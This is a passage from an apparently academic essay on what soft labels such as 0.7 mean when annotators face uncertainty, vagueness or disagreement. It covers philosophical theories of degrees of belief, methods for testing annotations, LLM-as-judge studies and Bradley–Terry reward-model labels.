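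If no vague word is involved, S is true to degree 1 or 0 in every world. The sum is then the total probability of the worlds in which S is true, which is an ordinary credence. If the person knows all the relevant facts, one world has a probability of 1, and the sum equals the degree of truth of S in that world. Compound claims follow the rules of probability in the first case and the rules of Smith's degree theory, which uses the minimum for "and", in the second.

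In cases that mix uncertainty and vagueness, we calculate the compound claim's value in each world and then average those values. The table shows the results for four states of knowledge about Don, each of which gives "Don is tall" the value 0.7.

| What the person knows | "Tall" | "Tall and not tall" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance that Don is clearly tall, 30% that he clearly isn't | 0.7 | 0 |
| Equal chances of degree 1 and degree 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
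| Equal chances of degree 0.9 and degree 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Don is certainly tall to degree 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the second row, the contradiction is true to degree 0 if Don is clearly tall and to degree 0.4 if he is not, so its average degree of truth is 0.2. The 0.7 alone is not enough to calculate this average.

### One tendency to act

Smith's main argument for a single number is based on how people act. Following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, he treats a degree of belief as the strength of a person's tendency to act as if the claim were true. Suppose you are unsure how a dog called Fido behaves, and "dangerous" is also a vague word. When Fido barks, you may back away slowly or run away screaming, but not both at once. Smith concludes that you can't have both a strong and a weak tendency to act as if Fido is dangerous, so uncertainty and vagueness must combine into one degree of belief.

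Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, agrees that people perform one action at a time but denies that this conclusion follows. Many tendencies are compatible with the same action, and some never show up in action. Someone who backs away from Fido may be fairly sure that he bites, or may know him well and consider him a borderline case of a dangerous dog. The single action doesn't show that these two attitudes have a common scale.

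### When informed people differ

Keefe's first objection is that the formula takes the degree of truth from the world and not from the person. Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, and Tek is borderline tall. Bob uses the word "tall" more generously, so he is a little more inclined than Cam to call Tek tall, and it seems natural to say that he has the higher degree of belief. But since neither is uncertain about Tek's height, the formula contains a single world and gives both men the same degree of belief, equal to the actual degree of truth.

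Keefe argues that this objection doesn't extend to ordinary probability, even though ordinary probability also averages over objective truth values. In the ordinary case, people can still differ in how likely they think each world is, but the formula doesn't let them differ when only vagueness remains.

Smith could reply by letting each person use their own estimate of the degree. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, derives a version of the formula that suits this reply:

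$$b(S)=\sum_x x\,P(v(S)=x).$$

Here P(v(S) = x) is the person's own credence that S is true to degree x. To use it for Bob and Cam, we have to allow possibilities in which Tek's height is the same but the degree to which he is tall differs. If Bob thinks degrees of 0.6 and 0.8 are equally likely, his degree of belief is 0.7. If Cam thinks 0.5 and 0.7 are equally likely, his is 0.6.

This meets the objection, but it makes the theory less informative. Bob and Cam now disagree about something that measuring Tek can't settle, and it isn't clear what would make either estimate correct. On Smith's view, a vague word has many acceptable interpretations, so there may be no single degree for them to estimate. He could say that Bob and Cam each use an acceptable interpretation. But if Bob's "estimate" is just how strongly he is inclined to call Tek tall, then for a man whose height Bob knows, the formula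 reduces to the claim that Bob's degree of belief equals itself. The formula still explains how he should combine that inclination with uncertainty about somebody else's height, but not where the inclination comes from.

The weaker theory may be enough for soft labels. An annotator who enters 0.7 for Tek gives an estimate of the degree, or an inclination that resembles one, and the developer needs a rule for averaging such numbers. But the developer can't assume that two informed annotators who enter different numbers have different information.

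### Choices that the number does not settle

Keefe's other objection is that people's tendencies to act on borderline cases don't follow a single pattern. A coach who wants a tall player may well choose the taller of two borderline candidates. But in an example Keefe adapts from Dorothy Edgington, someone who wants coffee may have no wish for a drink on the borderline between coffee and tea, and no greater wish for one closer to coffee.

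One could say that this person really wants something that is definitely coffee. Keefe accepts that this may deal with the coffee example, but thinks other patterns are just as reasonable. For example, someone's willingness to accept cases might be high near the clear end and fall quickly towards the middle. One could also restrict the theory to people for whom "the taller the better" is true, as Smith does in his version of the basketball example. But the coach's choice then depends on believing that one player is taller than the other, and the vague claim "he is tall" doesn't help explain it.

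The single number is sufficient when value rises linearly with degree of truth. Suppose a drink that is coffee to degree x is worth u(x) to someone. If u(x) = x, a drink with an expected truth value of 0.7 is worth 0.7 on average, however the 0.7 arose. Now suppose blends are worth less, so that u(x) = x². A machine that pours pure coffee 70% of the time and pure tea otherwise is worth 0.7 per cup on average, while a machine that always pours a blend of degree 0.7 is worth only 0.49. Someone with these tastes could pay 0.6 for a cup from the first machine but not for one from the second, although "this will be coffee" has the same expected truth value for both.

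A defender of Smith can answer that the two machines offer different outcomes, and that a rational person weighs each outcome by its own value. This defends the person's choices well, but it uses the probabilities and the degrees separately, so it gives up the claim that their combined value is the strength of a tendency to act. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) also concludes that the two kinds of belief should stay separate, using an example of two rational people who have identical preferences and the same combined degree of belief but make different decisions.

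Smith himself treats uncertainty and vagueness differently in betting. He thinks it irrational to make an ordinary bet on a claim that may turn out to be borderline, because nobody could settle the bet. If your 0.7 comes from not having seen Don, who is either clearly tall or clearly not, 70 pence is a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if he is tall. If it comes from seeing that he is borderline tall, you should refuse to bet at any price. Keefe points out that the combined number is then of little use unless you also know what went into it.

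She doubts that there is always an exact number to combine. Bets help us measure credences because we can ask which odds a person would accept, but without bets the questions become strange. To compare someone's belief that a ball is red with their belief that a rabbit is big, we would have to ask whether they would take the ball or the rabbit if they wanted a red ball and a big rabbit equally. Their choice might be arbitrary. When people are asked whether a man of borderline height is tall, they often say that they don't know, that he neither is nor isn't, or that he is "tallish". A labelling form with a slider turns all of these answers into numbers, even if the annotator had no number in mind.

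### Schiffer's two kinds of partial belief

Stephen Schiffer distinguishes standard partial belief, which expresses uncertainty and should obey the laws of probability, from "vague partial belief", which need not obey them. A fully informed person has vague partial belief when considering a borderline case.

Standard and vague partial beliefs can combine differently in compound claims. If you have a standard partial belief of 0.5 that each of two separate coins will land heads, you should believe to degree 0.25 that both will. If a man is borderline bald and borderline tall, and you have a vague partial belief of 0.5 in each claim, your belief that he is bald and tall may also be 0.5, because you aren't guessing about his hair or his height.

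Schiffer defines vagueness in terms of these states of mind, whereas Smith starts from degrees of truth. The case of Bob and Cam therefore doesn't count against Schiffer's view, because two people can differ in their vague partial beliefs as easily as in any other attitude.

A single number is hard to assign when uncertainty and vagueness both apply to the same claim, as when we judge whether a man is tall but can only guess his height. Keefe describes a view on which a person has a separate degree of belief of each kind in such a claim, with few constraints on how the two are related. An annotator who held this view would need to give two numbers, and a developer who wanted one label would still have to choose a rule for combining them, such as Smith's average. Smith uses his argument from action against the view that a person has two strengths of belief in one claim, so anyone who finds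 Keefe's replies convincing has less reason to reject Schiffer's view.

### Edgington's verities

Edgington, whose degrees obey the rules of probability, calls them verities and describes a claim's verity as its closeness to clear truth. Her rule for "and" is

$$v(A\text{ and }B)=v(A)\times v(B\text{ given }A),$$

where the last term is the verity that B would have if we decided to count A as true. If we decide to count a borderline reply as rude, "it is not rude" has a verity of 0, so "rude and not rude" has a verity of 0 as well.

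One of Edgington's arguments compares two balls. The first is clearly red and borderline small, and the second is borderline red and borderline small. If every borderline claim has the value 0.5, the minimum rule gives "red and small" a value of 0.5 for both balls, although the first seems a better example of a small red ball. Her rule gives 0.5 for the first ball and 0.25 for the second, provided that counting the second ball as red doesn't change the value of "small".

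She also compares the sorites paradox with a lottery. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" has a probability of 0.999 for every ticket, yet one ticket is certain to win. Small doubts about the premises add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Small losses of truth add up in the same way in the sorites argument.

Verities can replace Smith's degrees in the formula for expected truth value. Verities obey the probability rules, and so does an average of them, so the number that combines uncertainty and vagueness then has the structure of an ordinary probability. With verities, "tall and not tall" gets 0 in all four rows of the table about Don.

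A supervaluationist can get similar numbers by measuring the proportion of admissible boundaries on which a claim is true. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, finds half-believing a contradiction implausible and recommends these degrees to readers who agree. Keefe allows the proportions as a tool for modelling beliefs but denies that they are degrees of truth, because she holds that a borderline claim is neither true nor false.

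### What betting and accuracy arguments prove

Philosophers have two well-known arguments that credences should obey the probability rules. A Dutch book argument shows that someone whose credences break the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. An accuracy argument shows that, for any credences that break the rules, some other set would be closer to the truth whatever happens. Both arguments also work when truth comes in degrees.

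Milne's version of a bet pays in proportion to how true the claim is. If you buy a bet on A at a price of p per unit of stake S, your gain is

$$(v(A)-p)\,S.$$

When A is simply true or false, this is an ordinary bet. When A is true to degree 0.7 and the price is 0.6, you gain a tenth of the stake. Milne points out that the gain at degree x is always a weighted average of the gains at the two extremes:

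$$G_x=x\,G_1+(1-x)\,G_0.$$

A bet that loses whether A is completely true or completely false therefore also loses at every degree of truth in between, so the standard proofs need little change.

Suppose someone believes "Don is tall" to degree 0.7 and "Don is not tall" to degree 0.5, treats these numbers as fair prices for bets on the two sentences, and buys both bets for 1.2. If Don is tall to degree x, the bets pay x and 1 − x, which add up to 1, so the buyer loses 0.2 whatever Don's height. In *A note on the Dutch Book method*, Paris (2001) gave a general proof of this argument that also covers many non-classical logics. As Williams explains the result, a set of beliefs is safe from a sure loss if and only if each degree of belief equals the sentence's expected truth value, with the same probabilities for the possible worlds used for every sentence.

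The accuracy argument, which Williams adapts from the philosopher James Joyce, can use the squared error familiar from training. Compare the beliefs 0.7 and 0.5 with 0.6 and 0.4. If Don is tall to degree x, the total squared errors are

$$(0.7-x)^2+(0.5-(1-x))^2=2(x-0.6)^2+0.02$$

for the first pair and 2(x − 0.6)² for the second. The second pair is closer to the truth by 0.02 whatever Don's height is. With squared error, every set of beliefs that is not a set of expected truth values has a rival that beats it in this way, and no set of expected truth values does.

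These results strongly constrain how beliefs must fit together, whether "and" follows the minimum rule or Edgington's, but they barely constrain any single belief. A belief of 0.7 in "Don is tall" passes both tests as long as the claim is true to degree at least 0.7 in some possible world and at most 0.7 in another. The theorems also start from degrees of truth rather than proving that they exist, because the first step is to assign a number to each borderline case. Williams makes clear how much one has to assume to do this.

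The accuracy argument depends on how strongly someone who knew all the facts should believe a borderline claim, and the betting argument depends on how much a fair bookmaker should pay on it. Williams considers logics with a third status besides true and false. Someone who knew all the facts might reject claims with that status, accept them fully or believe them to degree 0.5, and each option produces different rules for belief. *nonclassical probability convex hulls and dutch books* (2022) also warns that a claim's truth value may not be enough to determine what such a person should believe.

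The two assignments can also conflict. Suppose an all-knowing person should half-believe that a borderline reply is both rude and not rude, but bookmakers pay only on completely true claims. Half-belief is then perfectly accurate, but anyone who pays 0.5 for a bet on the contradiction always loses the money. Williams suggests that the belief and the payout should match, but leaves open which explains the other.

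The payment on a bet could rise with the claim's degree of truth without equaling it. Milne notes that a bookmaker could apply any increasing function that keeps 0 and 1 fixed, such as squaring, so that a claim true to degree 0.7 pays 0.49. He calls the resulting probabilities distorted, because a claim could be more than 0.6 true in every possible world and still have a probability below 0.6. His objection is reasonable if the original degrees were already a proper measure, but if only their order is meaningful, the original scale is no more correct than the squared one.

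Keefe also doubts that bets with partial winnings could exist in practice, since nobody could agree on the payout. Soft-label training comes close to such a bet. The loss function scores the model against the stored 0.7, so the annotators in effect set the payout when they enter the label. The loss can then be calculated, but 0.7 may still be the wrong degree of truth.

Williams also describes a different attitude to a claim that is true to degree 0.7. An ideal judge might be disposed to say "true" 70% of the time and "false" otherwise, without ever half-believing anything. If such a judge labelled a borderline reply ten times, they would probably give about seven ones and three zeros. The labels would average about 0.7 and look like a split vote, even though one person with no doubts about the facts produced them all.

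### When an average is definitely wrong

In *Classicism and Indeterminacy* (2011), Williams explores a view of vagueness on which averaging is a mistake. On this view, every claim is either true or false, and one boundary for "red" is correct, but it is indeterminate which one. Epistemicism instead treats the boundary as a hidden fact.

Suppose a bag contains a colored patch that has a 50% chance of being clearly red and a 50% chance of being a borderline shade. Suppose also that there are only two candidate boundaries for "red", one that includes the borderline shade and one that excludes it. If the first is correct, the patch is certain to be red, and your credence should be 1. If the second is correct, your credence should be 0.5. Smith's formula, with a degree of truth of 0.5 for the borderline shade, gives 0.75. On the view Williams describes, 0.75 is definitely wrong, because it is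 wrong on both boundaries.

Uncertainty about facts works differently, which Williams shows with a story about ten miners. They are all in one of two shafts, but you don't know which, and a flood is coming. If you block the right shaft, everyone lives. If you block the wrong one, all ten die. If you do nothing, one dies. With even chances, blocking a shaft loses five lives on average, so doing nothing is best, although it wouldn't be if you knew where the miners were. Compromise is sensible here because it protects you against being wrong. According to Williams, vagueness gives no such reason to compromise. Someone who wants a red patch may act as if the one in the bag is certainly red, or as if it has an even chance of being red, but not as if the chance were 75%.

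The example shows that Smith's formula depends on his theory of vagueness and is not a neutral way to process labels. Smith would reject the example's starting point, since he thinks a borderline claim has an intermediate degree of truth. If half the annotators labeled such patches 1 and the other half labeled them 0.5, a model trained on the average would output 0.75, which no annotator gave and which the theory in the example rules out.

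### What a model learns from mixed labels

Training with squared error or cross-entropy teaches a flexible model the average target for each input. If the targets are degrees of truth, that average is an expected truth value. Suppose a model is given only the text of each reply, while annotators also see the conversation. Among many replies with the same text, half are rude to degree 0.9 in context and half to degree 0.5. If the annotators enter those numbers, the model learns to output 0.7. The proportions of the two kinds of reply in the training data replace the person's probabilities in Smith's formula.

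Annotators may be unsure and enter expected truth values instead. The model still learns the right overall average if their probabilities match how often each case occurs, because a properly weighted average of averages equals the overall average. If annotators overestimate how often slang is insulting, the model learns the same mistake.

The output does not reveal how much of it came from each source. Let X be the degree of truth of a reply and m its average over all the replies that the model cannot tell apart. Then

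$$m(1-m)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+E[X(1-X)].$$

The variance measures how much the degree differs between those replies, which is the uncertainty that further information could remove. The other term measures vagueness, since it is zero if every reply is clearly rude or clearly not rude and largest if every reply has degree 0.5. An output of 0.7 fixes the total at 0.21. If every reply is clear, all of that is variance. If half the replies have degree 0.9 and half have 0.5, the variance is 0.04 and vagueness accounts for the other 0.17. If every reply has degree 0.7, the variance is zero and the total is all vagueness. Showing the model the conversation could make its answer more accurate in the first two cases, but in the last case 0.7 is already the best answer.

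A second output, trained on the squares of the labels, could separate the three cases. It would learn 0.7, 0.53 and 0.49, respectively, and subtracting 0.49, the square of the average label, from each gives the variance. This works only if the dataset contains a degree for each reply. If it stores the average, 0.7, for every reply, the second output is always 0.49 and everything looks like vagueness. If annotators may answer only "yes" or "no", every label equals its own square, so the second output is 0.7 and everything looks like uncertainty. Disagreement also adds to the variance. If Bob and Cam give the same reply different degrees, the calculation treats the difference as something the model could learn from more information about the reply.

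## How to tell the readings apart when collecting labels

A label of 0.7 could come from an unknown word, a split vote or a borderline reply, but the people collecting labels can find out which by asking annotators a few more questions. The table shows the predicted results of four tests on the three rude replies from earlier.

| Test | Unknown word | Split vote | Borderline reply |
|---|---|---|---|
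| Give annotators the missing facts | The label moves to 0 or 1 | The label stays at 0.7 | The label stays at 0.7 |
| Ask the same people "yes or no?" again | Some may change their answers | They repeat their answers | Some may change their answers |
| Ask each person for a number | Everyone says about 0.7 | Seven say 1 and three say 0 | Everyone says about 0.7 |
| Ask about "rude and not rude" | 0 | 0 | 0.3 under the minimum rule, 0 under Edgington's |

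No single test separates all three cases. Asking each person for a number identifies disagreement, and then giving them the facts separates uncertainty from partial truth.

### Supplying the missing facts

In the simplest version of this test, annotators label a reply, read the dictionary entry for the slang word and label the reply again. Giving the entry to a randomly chosen half of the annotators is safer, because people sometimes change their answers just from seeing a reply twice.

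The researcher has to check each reply separately, because the dictionary can change the labels without changing their average. Suppose 100 replies each contain a different unfamiliar word, and annotators label each one 0.7. If those credences are well calibrated, the annotators will change about 70 of the labels to 1 and 30 to 0 after using the dictionary, and the average will still be 0.7.

Some labels will move without reaching 0 or 1. In the example of Don, whose height is either 186 or 180 cm, measuring him moves the label for "tall" from 0.7 to 0.9 or 0.5. The label moves because his height was unknown, and it stays between 0 and 1 because "tall" is vague.

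A label that stays the same after annotators receive more facts is weaker evidence than one that changes, because the researcher may have supplied the wrong facts. For example, a dictionary entry doesn't help an annotator who wants to know whether the two speakers are friends.

*Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus* (Crosscombe and Lawry, 2016) points out that learning Ethel is borderline short tells us something about her height, while learning only that nobody knows whether she is short does not. This suggests another check, which is to measure everyone whose label for "tall" is 0.5. If the labels mark borderline cases, the heights will cluster around 180 cm. If the annotators were guessing from names alone, the heights will vary much more. This works well for height, but we have no comparable way to measure rudeness.

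### Asking the same person again

Asking people the same question twice shows how much of a split comes from individuals wavering. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the chance that annotator i says "yes" to a given reply on any one occasion, and suppose these chances average 0.7. The formula that split m(1 − m) into uncertainty and vagueness now splits 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 into the variance of p<sub>i</sub>, which measures lasting differences between people, and the average of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>), which measures wavering within them. If a person's two answers are independent, they differ with probability 2p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>), so wavering equals half the rate at which people contradict themselves. If nobody contradicts themselves, the whole 0.21 comes from lasting differences. If 42% do, everybody has the same 70% chance of saying "yes". If 20% do, wavering accounts for 0.10 and lasting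 differences for 0.11.

Annotators who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. Collins and colleagues repeated two photographs in each batch of 27 and found no significant variation in people's answers, but those people had seen the same photographs only minutes earlier. Models used as labellers also need to be tested on repeated items. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language models used as judges often give inconsistent scores when they rate the same material again. Ten scores from one such model may therefore vary without representing ten points of view.

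Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, add more sources of variation. They describe the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

$$Y_{ijt}\sim f(\mu_j+\delta_{ij},\;\beta_j,\;\rho_i,\;\sigma_{ijt}).$$

Here μ<sub>j</sub> is the interpretation of the item that people share, and δ<sub>ij</sub> is the lasting difference between that interpretation and the annotator's own. The term β<sub>j</sub> represents the item's difficulty, ρ<sub>i</sub> the annotator's general habits, such as strictness, and σ<sub>ijt</sub> momentary influences, such as tiredness.

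If each person labels each item only once, nobody can tell a lasting personal interpretation from a momentary lapse, because either could explain the answer. Having people label the same items again solves this problem, but it doesn't separate the shared interpretation of an item from its difficulty, since both affect everyone who labels it. If most people answer "no", the correct answer may be "no", or it may be "yes" but hard to see. Distinguishing these requires a reference answer that doesn't come from the votes.

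Asking someone the same question again also doesn't show why their answers vary. A person may switch between "yes" and "no" because they are guessing at a word, because the case is borderline or because they have stopped paying attention.

### A number from every annotator

Collins and colleagues showed that a few graded answers can replace many votes. Soft labels made from the graded answers of about six annotators per photograph trained classifiers that performed about as well as those trained on the votes of about 51. When the classifiers trained on one annotator's label at a time, the graded labels did slightly better on most measures. Graded answers need fewer annotators but take more time in total. A graded answer took a median of 32 seconds and a vote about 1.8, so six graded answers took about 192 seconds per photograph, compared with about 92 for 51 votes.

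The separate numbers are what distinguish the readings, so a dataset that keeps only the average loses the result of the test. The wording of the question matters too. Collins and colleagues also asked annotators to consider how 100 other online workers might respond. Someone who was sure that a photograph showed a frog, but expected 30 of the 100 to see a bird, could reasonably have entered 70%. That number is a prediction of an annotator share and not the person's own credence. A researcher can avoid the confusion by asking separate questions:

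- How likely is it that this word is an insult?
- How rude is this reply, from 0 to 1?
- How many of 100 readers would call it rude?

An offended reader in the split vote might answer 1 to the question about degree and 70 to the one about other readers. For the borderline reply, the same reader might answer 0.7 and 100, expecting that everyone would say "yes" if they had to choose. These answers are rough measurements. Collins and colleagues warn that one person's 50% may not mean the same as another's.

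Pavlovic and colleagues offered annotators an "unsure" option for each handwritten digit, which gives some of the same information without numbers. In one of their examples, the annotators disagreed although none chose "unsure", which suggests a careless answer or a difference in how people saw the digit. In others, four of six or six of ten annotators were unsure, which suggests doubt within each person. People differ in how doubtful they have to be before they choose "unsure", and the averaged labels ignore this difference.

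### Choosing every reasonable answer

An annotator who thinks that both "rude" and "not rude" are reasonable can't say so on a form that accepts only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares such forced choices with "response sets", in which people select every answer that could reasonably apply. Different response sets can produce the same forced choices, as in these three invented groups.

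| | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | "Yes" votes from those who accept both | Total "yes" votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 30% | 0% | – | 70% |
| Group B | 40% | 0% | 60% | Half | 70% |
| Group C | 0% | 0% | 100% | Seven in ten | 70% |

All three groups produce the label 0.7, but the share who find "no" reasonable is 30% in group A, 60% in group B and 100% in group C. Group A contains two camps that reject each other's answer, while nobody in group C objects to either answer.

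Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if each possible set has its own option. Otherwise, infinitely many combinations fit the same votes. Adding a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no form meets this condition if annotators are told to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

They then measured how the problem affects the choice of an AI judge, a language model that rates other models' outputs in place of people. Developers usually pick the judge whose ratings best match human forced choices. The researchers asked how well that judge would filter content, or estimate how common a property such as toxicity is, if the correct result depended on people's response sets.

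Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that the usual methods picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked by their own method. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge of toxicity when ranked by forced-choice ratings, and Mistral Small was the second worst. When ranked by response sets instead, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

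These figures depend on simulated human answers. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the response sets using a number β, the probability that a person who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". If a fraction v voted "toxic", the fraction who find that answer reasonable is

$$v+\beta(1-v).$$

Suppose that 40% vote "toxic" on a comment and that a filter hides any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. If β = 0, that fraction is 0.40 and the comment stays up. If β = 0.3, the same votes give a fraction of 0.58 and the filter hides the comment.

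Guerdan and colleagues took their range for β from the AI judges, which had answered both kinds of question. When the judges rated the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 between models. The experiments therefore show how badly forced choices can mislead if people vary as much as models do in how they resolve such cases, but we don't yet know whether they do. The researchers also used one β for all the items in a task, which is unrealistic because someone who votes "not toxic" on a sarcastic comment is more likely to see the other side than someone who does so on a thank-you note.

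When β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, comparing the judge's full distribution of forced choices with the human one worked nearly as well as using response sets. Comparing labels chosen by vote worked less well, even when β was small. In the simulation, a developer who already had forced choices could get most of the benefit of response sets by collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items and using them to estimate β.

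A response set shows whether an annotator accepts both answers, but not why. Guerdan and colleagues use "rating indeterminacy" both for cases with missing context and for cases where the property isn't completely defined. An annotator who accepts both answers because they can't see the rest of the conversation is uncertain which is correct, and showing them the conversation should shrink their response set to one answer. If it doesn't, the case is probably borderline.

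### Asking about "not rude" and "rude and not rude"

If the answer for "rude" is 0.7, the answer for "not rude" should be 0.3 whether the numbers are credences, degrees of truth or shares of a forced vote. Asking about both labels therefore can't separate these three readings, but it does check that people use the scale consistently. Answers of 0.7 and 0.5 would be incoherent as credences but sensible as shares from response sets, because two tenths of the annotators could have accepted both labels.

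Asking whether the curt reply is "rude and not rude" is more informative, because only the minimum rule predicts an answer of 0.3. But people might also answer above 0 because they are bad at combining numbers, or because they take the question to mean "rude in one way but not in another", as when a polite sentence refuses a reasonable request. To rule out bad arithmetic, the researcher can ask the same people whether the slang word both is and isn't an insult. If they answer 0 there and about 0.3 for the curt reply, they are treating the two cases differently, as the minimum rule predicts. To rule out the "one way but not another" reading, the researcher can ask about something with only one relevant dimension, such as whether a man of known height is tall and not tall.

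### Separating mistakes from defensible answers

All these tests are less reliable if some of the labels are mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to find such mistakes by having four annotators label 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and write one sentence in support of each label, which gave 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator read all the explanations without names attached, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

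The researchers count a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejects their own explanation for it. By this standard, 129 of the 878 different labels that the pairs had received were errors. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of that rise is automatic, because discarding answers that other people reject leaves answers people agree on.

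The same label can count as an error when annotators judge their own explanations but as a defensible answer when their peers do. In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the price in the text is in cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected this explanation, but two of the other three accepted it.

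Self-judgement prevents a majority from overruling an annotator who consistently sees a sentence differently. But it misses any misunderstanding the annotator still has a month later, such as a wrong belief about what a slang word means. The annotators had also just read one another's reasons, so some may have given up a defensible view because a colleague argued better.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that the apparent source of the errors depends on how an error is defined. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, differences between sentence pairs (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) were larger than differences between annotators (0.30). When they counted labels that the same annotator later rejected, differences between annotators were much larger (1.19) and differences between pairs were close to zero (0.05).

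Chew and colleagues conclude that personal interpretations describe the data better than a single shared truth. The evidence for this is moderate. The study had only four annotators, too few to estimate the differences between them well. In a further analysis of who accepted whose explanations, the largest differences were in how strict the annotators were (1.08), followed by differences between sentence pairs (0.97). An annotator can be stricter than another without having a different interpretation. Some pairs of annotators did accept each other's reasoning unusually often (0.48), as people who share an interpretation would. But Chew and colleagues acknowledge that people who share a rule of thumb, or had the same training, would produce the same pattern.

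### What a model's uncertainty can reveal

Sorting the labels with a trained model would be cheaper than asking the extra questions. A common method is to train several models and compare their outputs. The average entropy of the individual outputs counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged output is usually higher, and the difference counts as epistemic uncertainty.

If every model outputs 0.7 for a reply, the total uncertainty of 0.61 is all aleatoric. If half of them output 0.9 and half 0.5, the average is still 0.7, but 0.51 of the total is aleatoric and 0.10 is epistemic. Given enough training data, all the models will output 0.7 for each of the three rude replies, so the method classes the uncertainty about all three as purely aleatoric, even for the one that an annotator could settle with a dictionary. The epistemic part measures how much the models still have to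 learn from more examples of the same kind, not what an annotator could learn by finding out more about the reply.

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, applied the method to online comments, each labelled with emotions by three to five people. They sampled 30 versions of a small classifier on top of an unchanged language model. Annotators tended to disagree more about emotions with more aleatoric uncertainty. The correlation was 0.49, but with only 23 emotions the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 0.78, and the correlation fell to 0.34 on the test data.

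The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.56, when the classifiers were trained on voted labels, which leave out the disagreement. Perhaps some emotions are hard to tell apart in writing, so people disagree about them and classifiers mix them up. A correlation between emotions can't show whether the people who disagreed about a particular comment were unsure, held different standards or faced a borderline case.

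Pavlovic and colleagues could compare models with people more directly because their annotators had marked where they were unsure. They collected about six sets of answers per image for samples from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and from a synthetic collection. The synthetic images were made by blending a model's representations of two different digits, and their original labels came from another model's probabilities. The most common human answer differed from the original top label for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the synthetic ones.

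On MNIST, a network's confidence correlated at −0.70 with the share of annotators who were unsure when it was trained on the human soft labels, and at −0.47 when it was trained on voted labels. Networks trained on the synthetic labels showed almost no such relationship. The researchers also checked how much of the benefit of soft labels comes from correcting wrong labels. On synthetic images that every annotator read the same way, relabelling alone raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points, and soft labels added another 4 to 7. On images that annotators read differently, relabelling added 1 to 4 points and soft labels added 4 to 6.

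A network can thus learn where people hesitate, but it learns this from labels that already contain the hesitation. Its output also doesn't show how to interpret those labels, since it can give 0.7 for an image from either collection, though the number may mean different things in each. Whoever wrote an MNIST digit meant it as a 7 or a 1, so 0.7 can be a credence about what the writer meant. Because nobody wrote the blended digits, there is no intended digit for a hesitating annotator to be uncertain about, and 0.7 is more naturally the degree to which the image looks like a 7, or the share of people who would read it as one.

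### What a dataset should record

For each answer, a dataset should record a code for the annotator, the date, the exact question, the options on the form and what the annotator could see, such as the single reply or the whole conversation. What the annotator could see matters because a claim that more information wouldn't change the label depends on what information the annotator already had. Chew and colleagues recommend that the same people label the same items, that some of them do so more than once, and that the dataset include relevant facts about the annotators, such as their expertise.

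If developers weight, smooth or rescale the answers, they should publish the original answers and the formula. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a label of 0.5 comes from counting "unsure" as half a "yes" or from an even split between "yes" and "no".

Asking the extra questions about every reply is too expensive, but a sample is enough. For a collection of 10,000 replies, a developer might choose 300 and ask several annotators for a number, every answer they find reasonable and a one-sentence explanation. A month later, the developer would give the same annotators the missing context and ask again. The 300 should include some replies on which the vote was unanimous, because annotators can all vote the same way on a borderline case.

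The documentation can then state what the number measures. A user who sees only "Rudeness: 0.7" has to guess what it means. If the documentation instead says "seven of ten adult readers in Britain, shown the whole conversation, answered yes to 'Is this reply rude?'", the user knows which further answers would prove it wrong.

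## Preference labels in reward models

Developers also train chatbots on comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. If seven of ten annotators choose response A, the pair gets the label 0.7. A reward model learns from many such pairs to score responses, and developers then train the chatbot to write responses with high scores.

A label of 0.7 for "A is better than B" can again mean several things. If the prompt is a mathematics problem and only one response is correct, the label can be a credence that A is the correct one. It can also be the share of annotators who prefer A, or the strength of the preference, meaning how much better A is. If ten annotators all find A slightly better, the share is 1 but the preference is weak.

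### From a share to a score difference

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=r_A-r_B.$$

When a developer trains on soft labels with cross-entropy, the best value for this probability is again the label itself. With a label of 0.7,

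$$e^{d}=\frac{0.7}{0.3},\qquad d=\ln\frac{7}{3}\approx 0.85.$$

A 55% share of the votes gives a reward difference of 0.20, a 90% share gives 2.20 and a 99% share gives 4.60. For a unanimous vote, no finite difference minimizes the preference loss, so the difference keeps growing until training stops or another part of the loss limits it.

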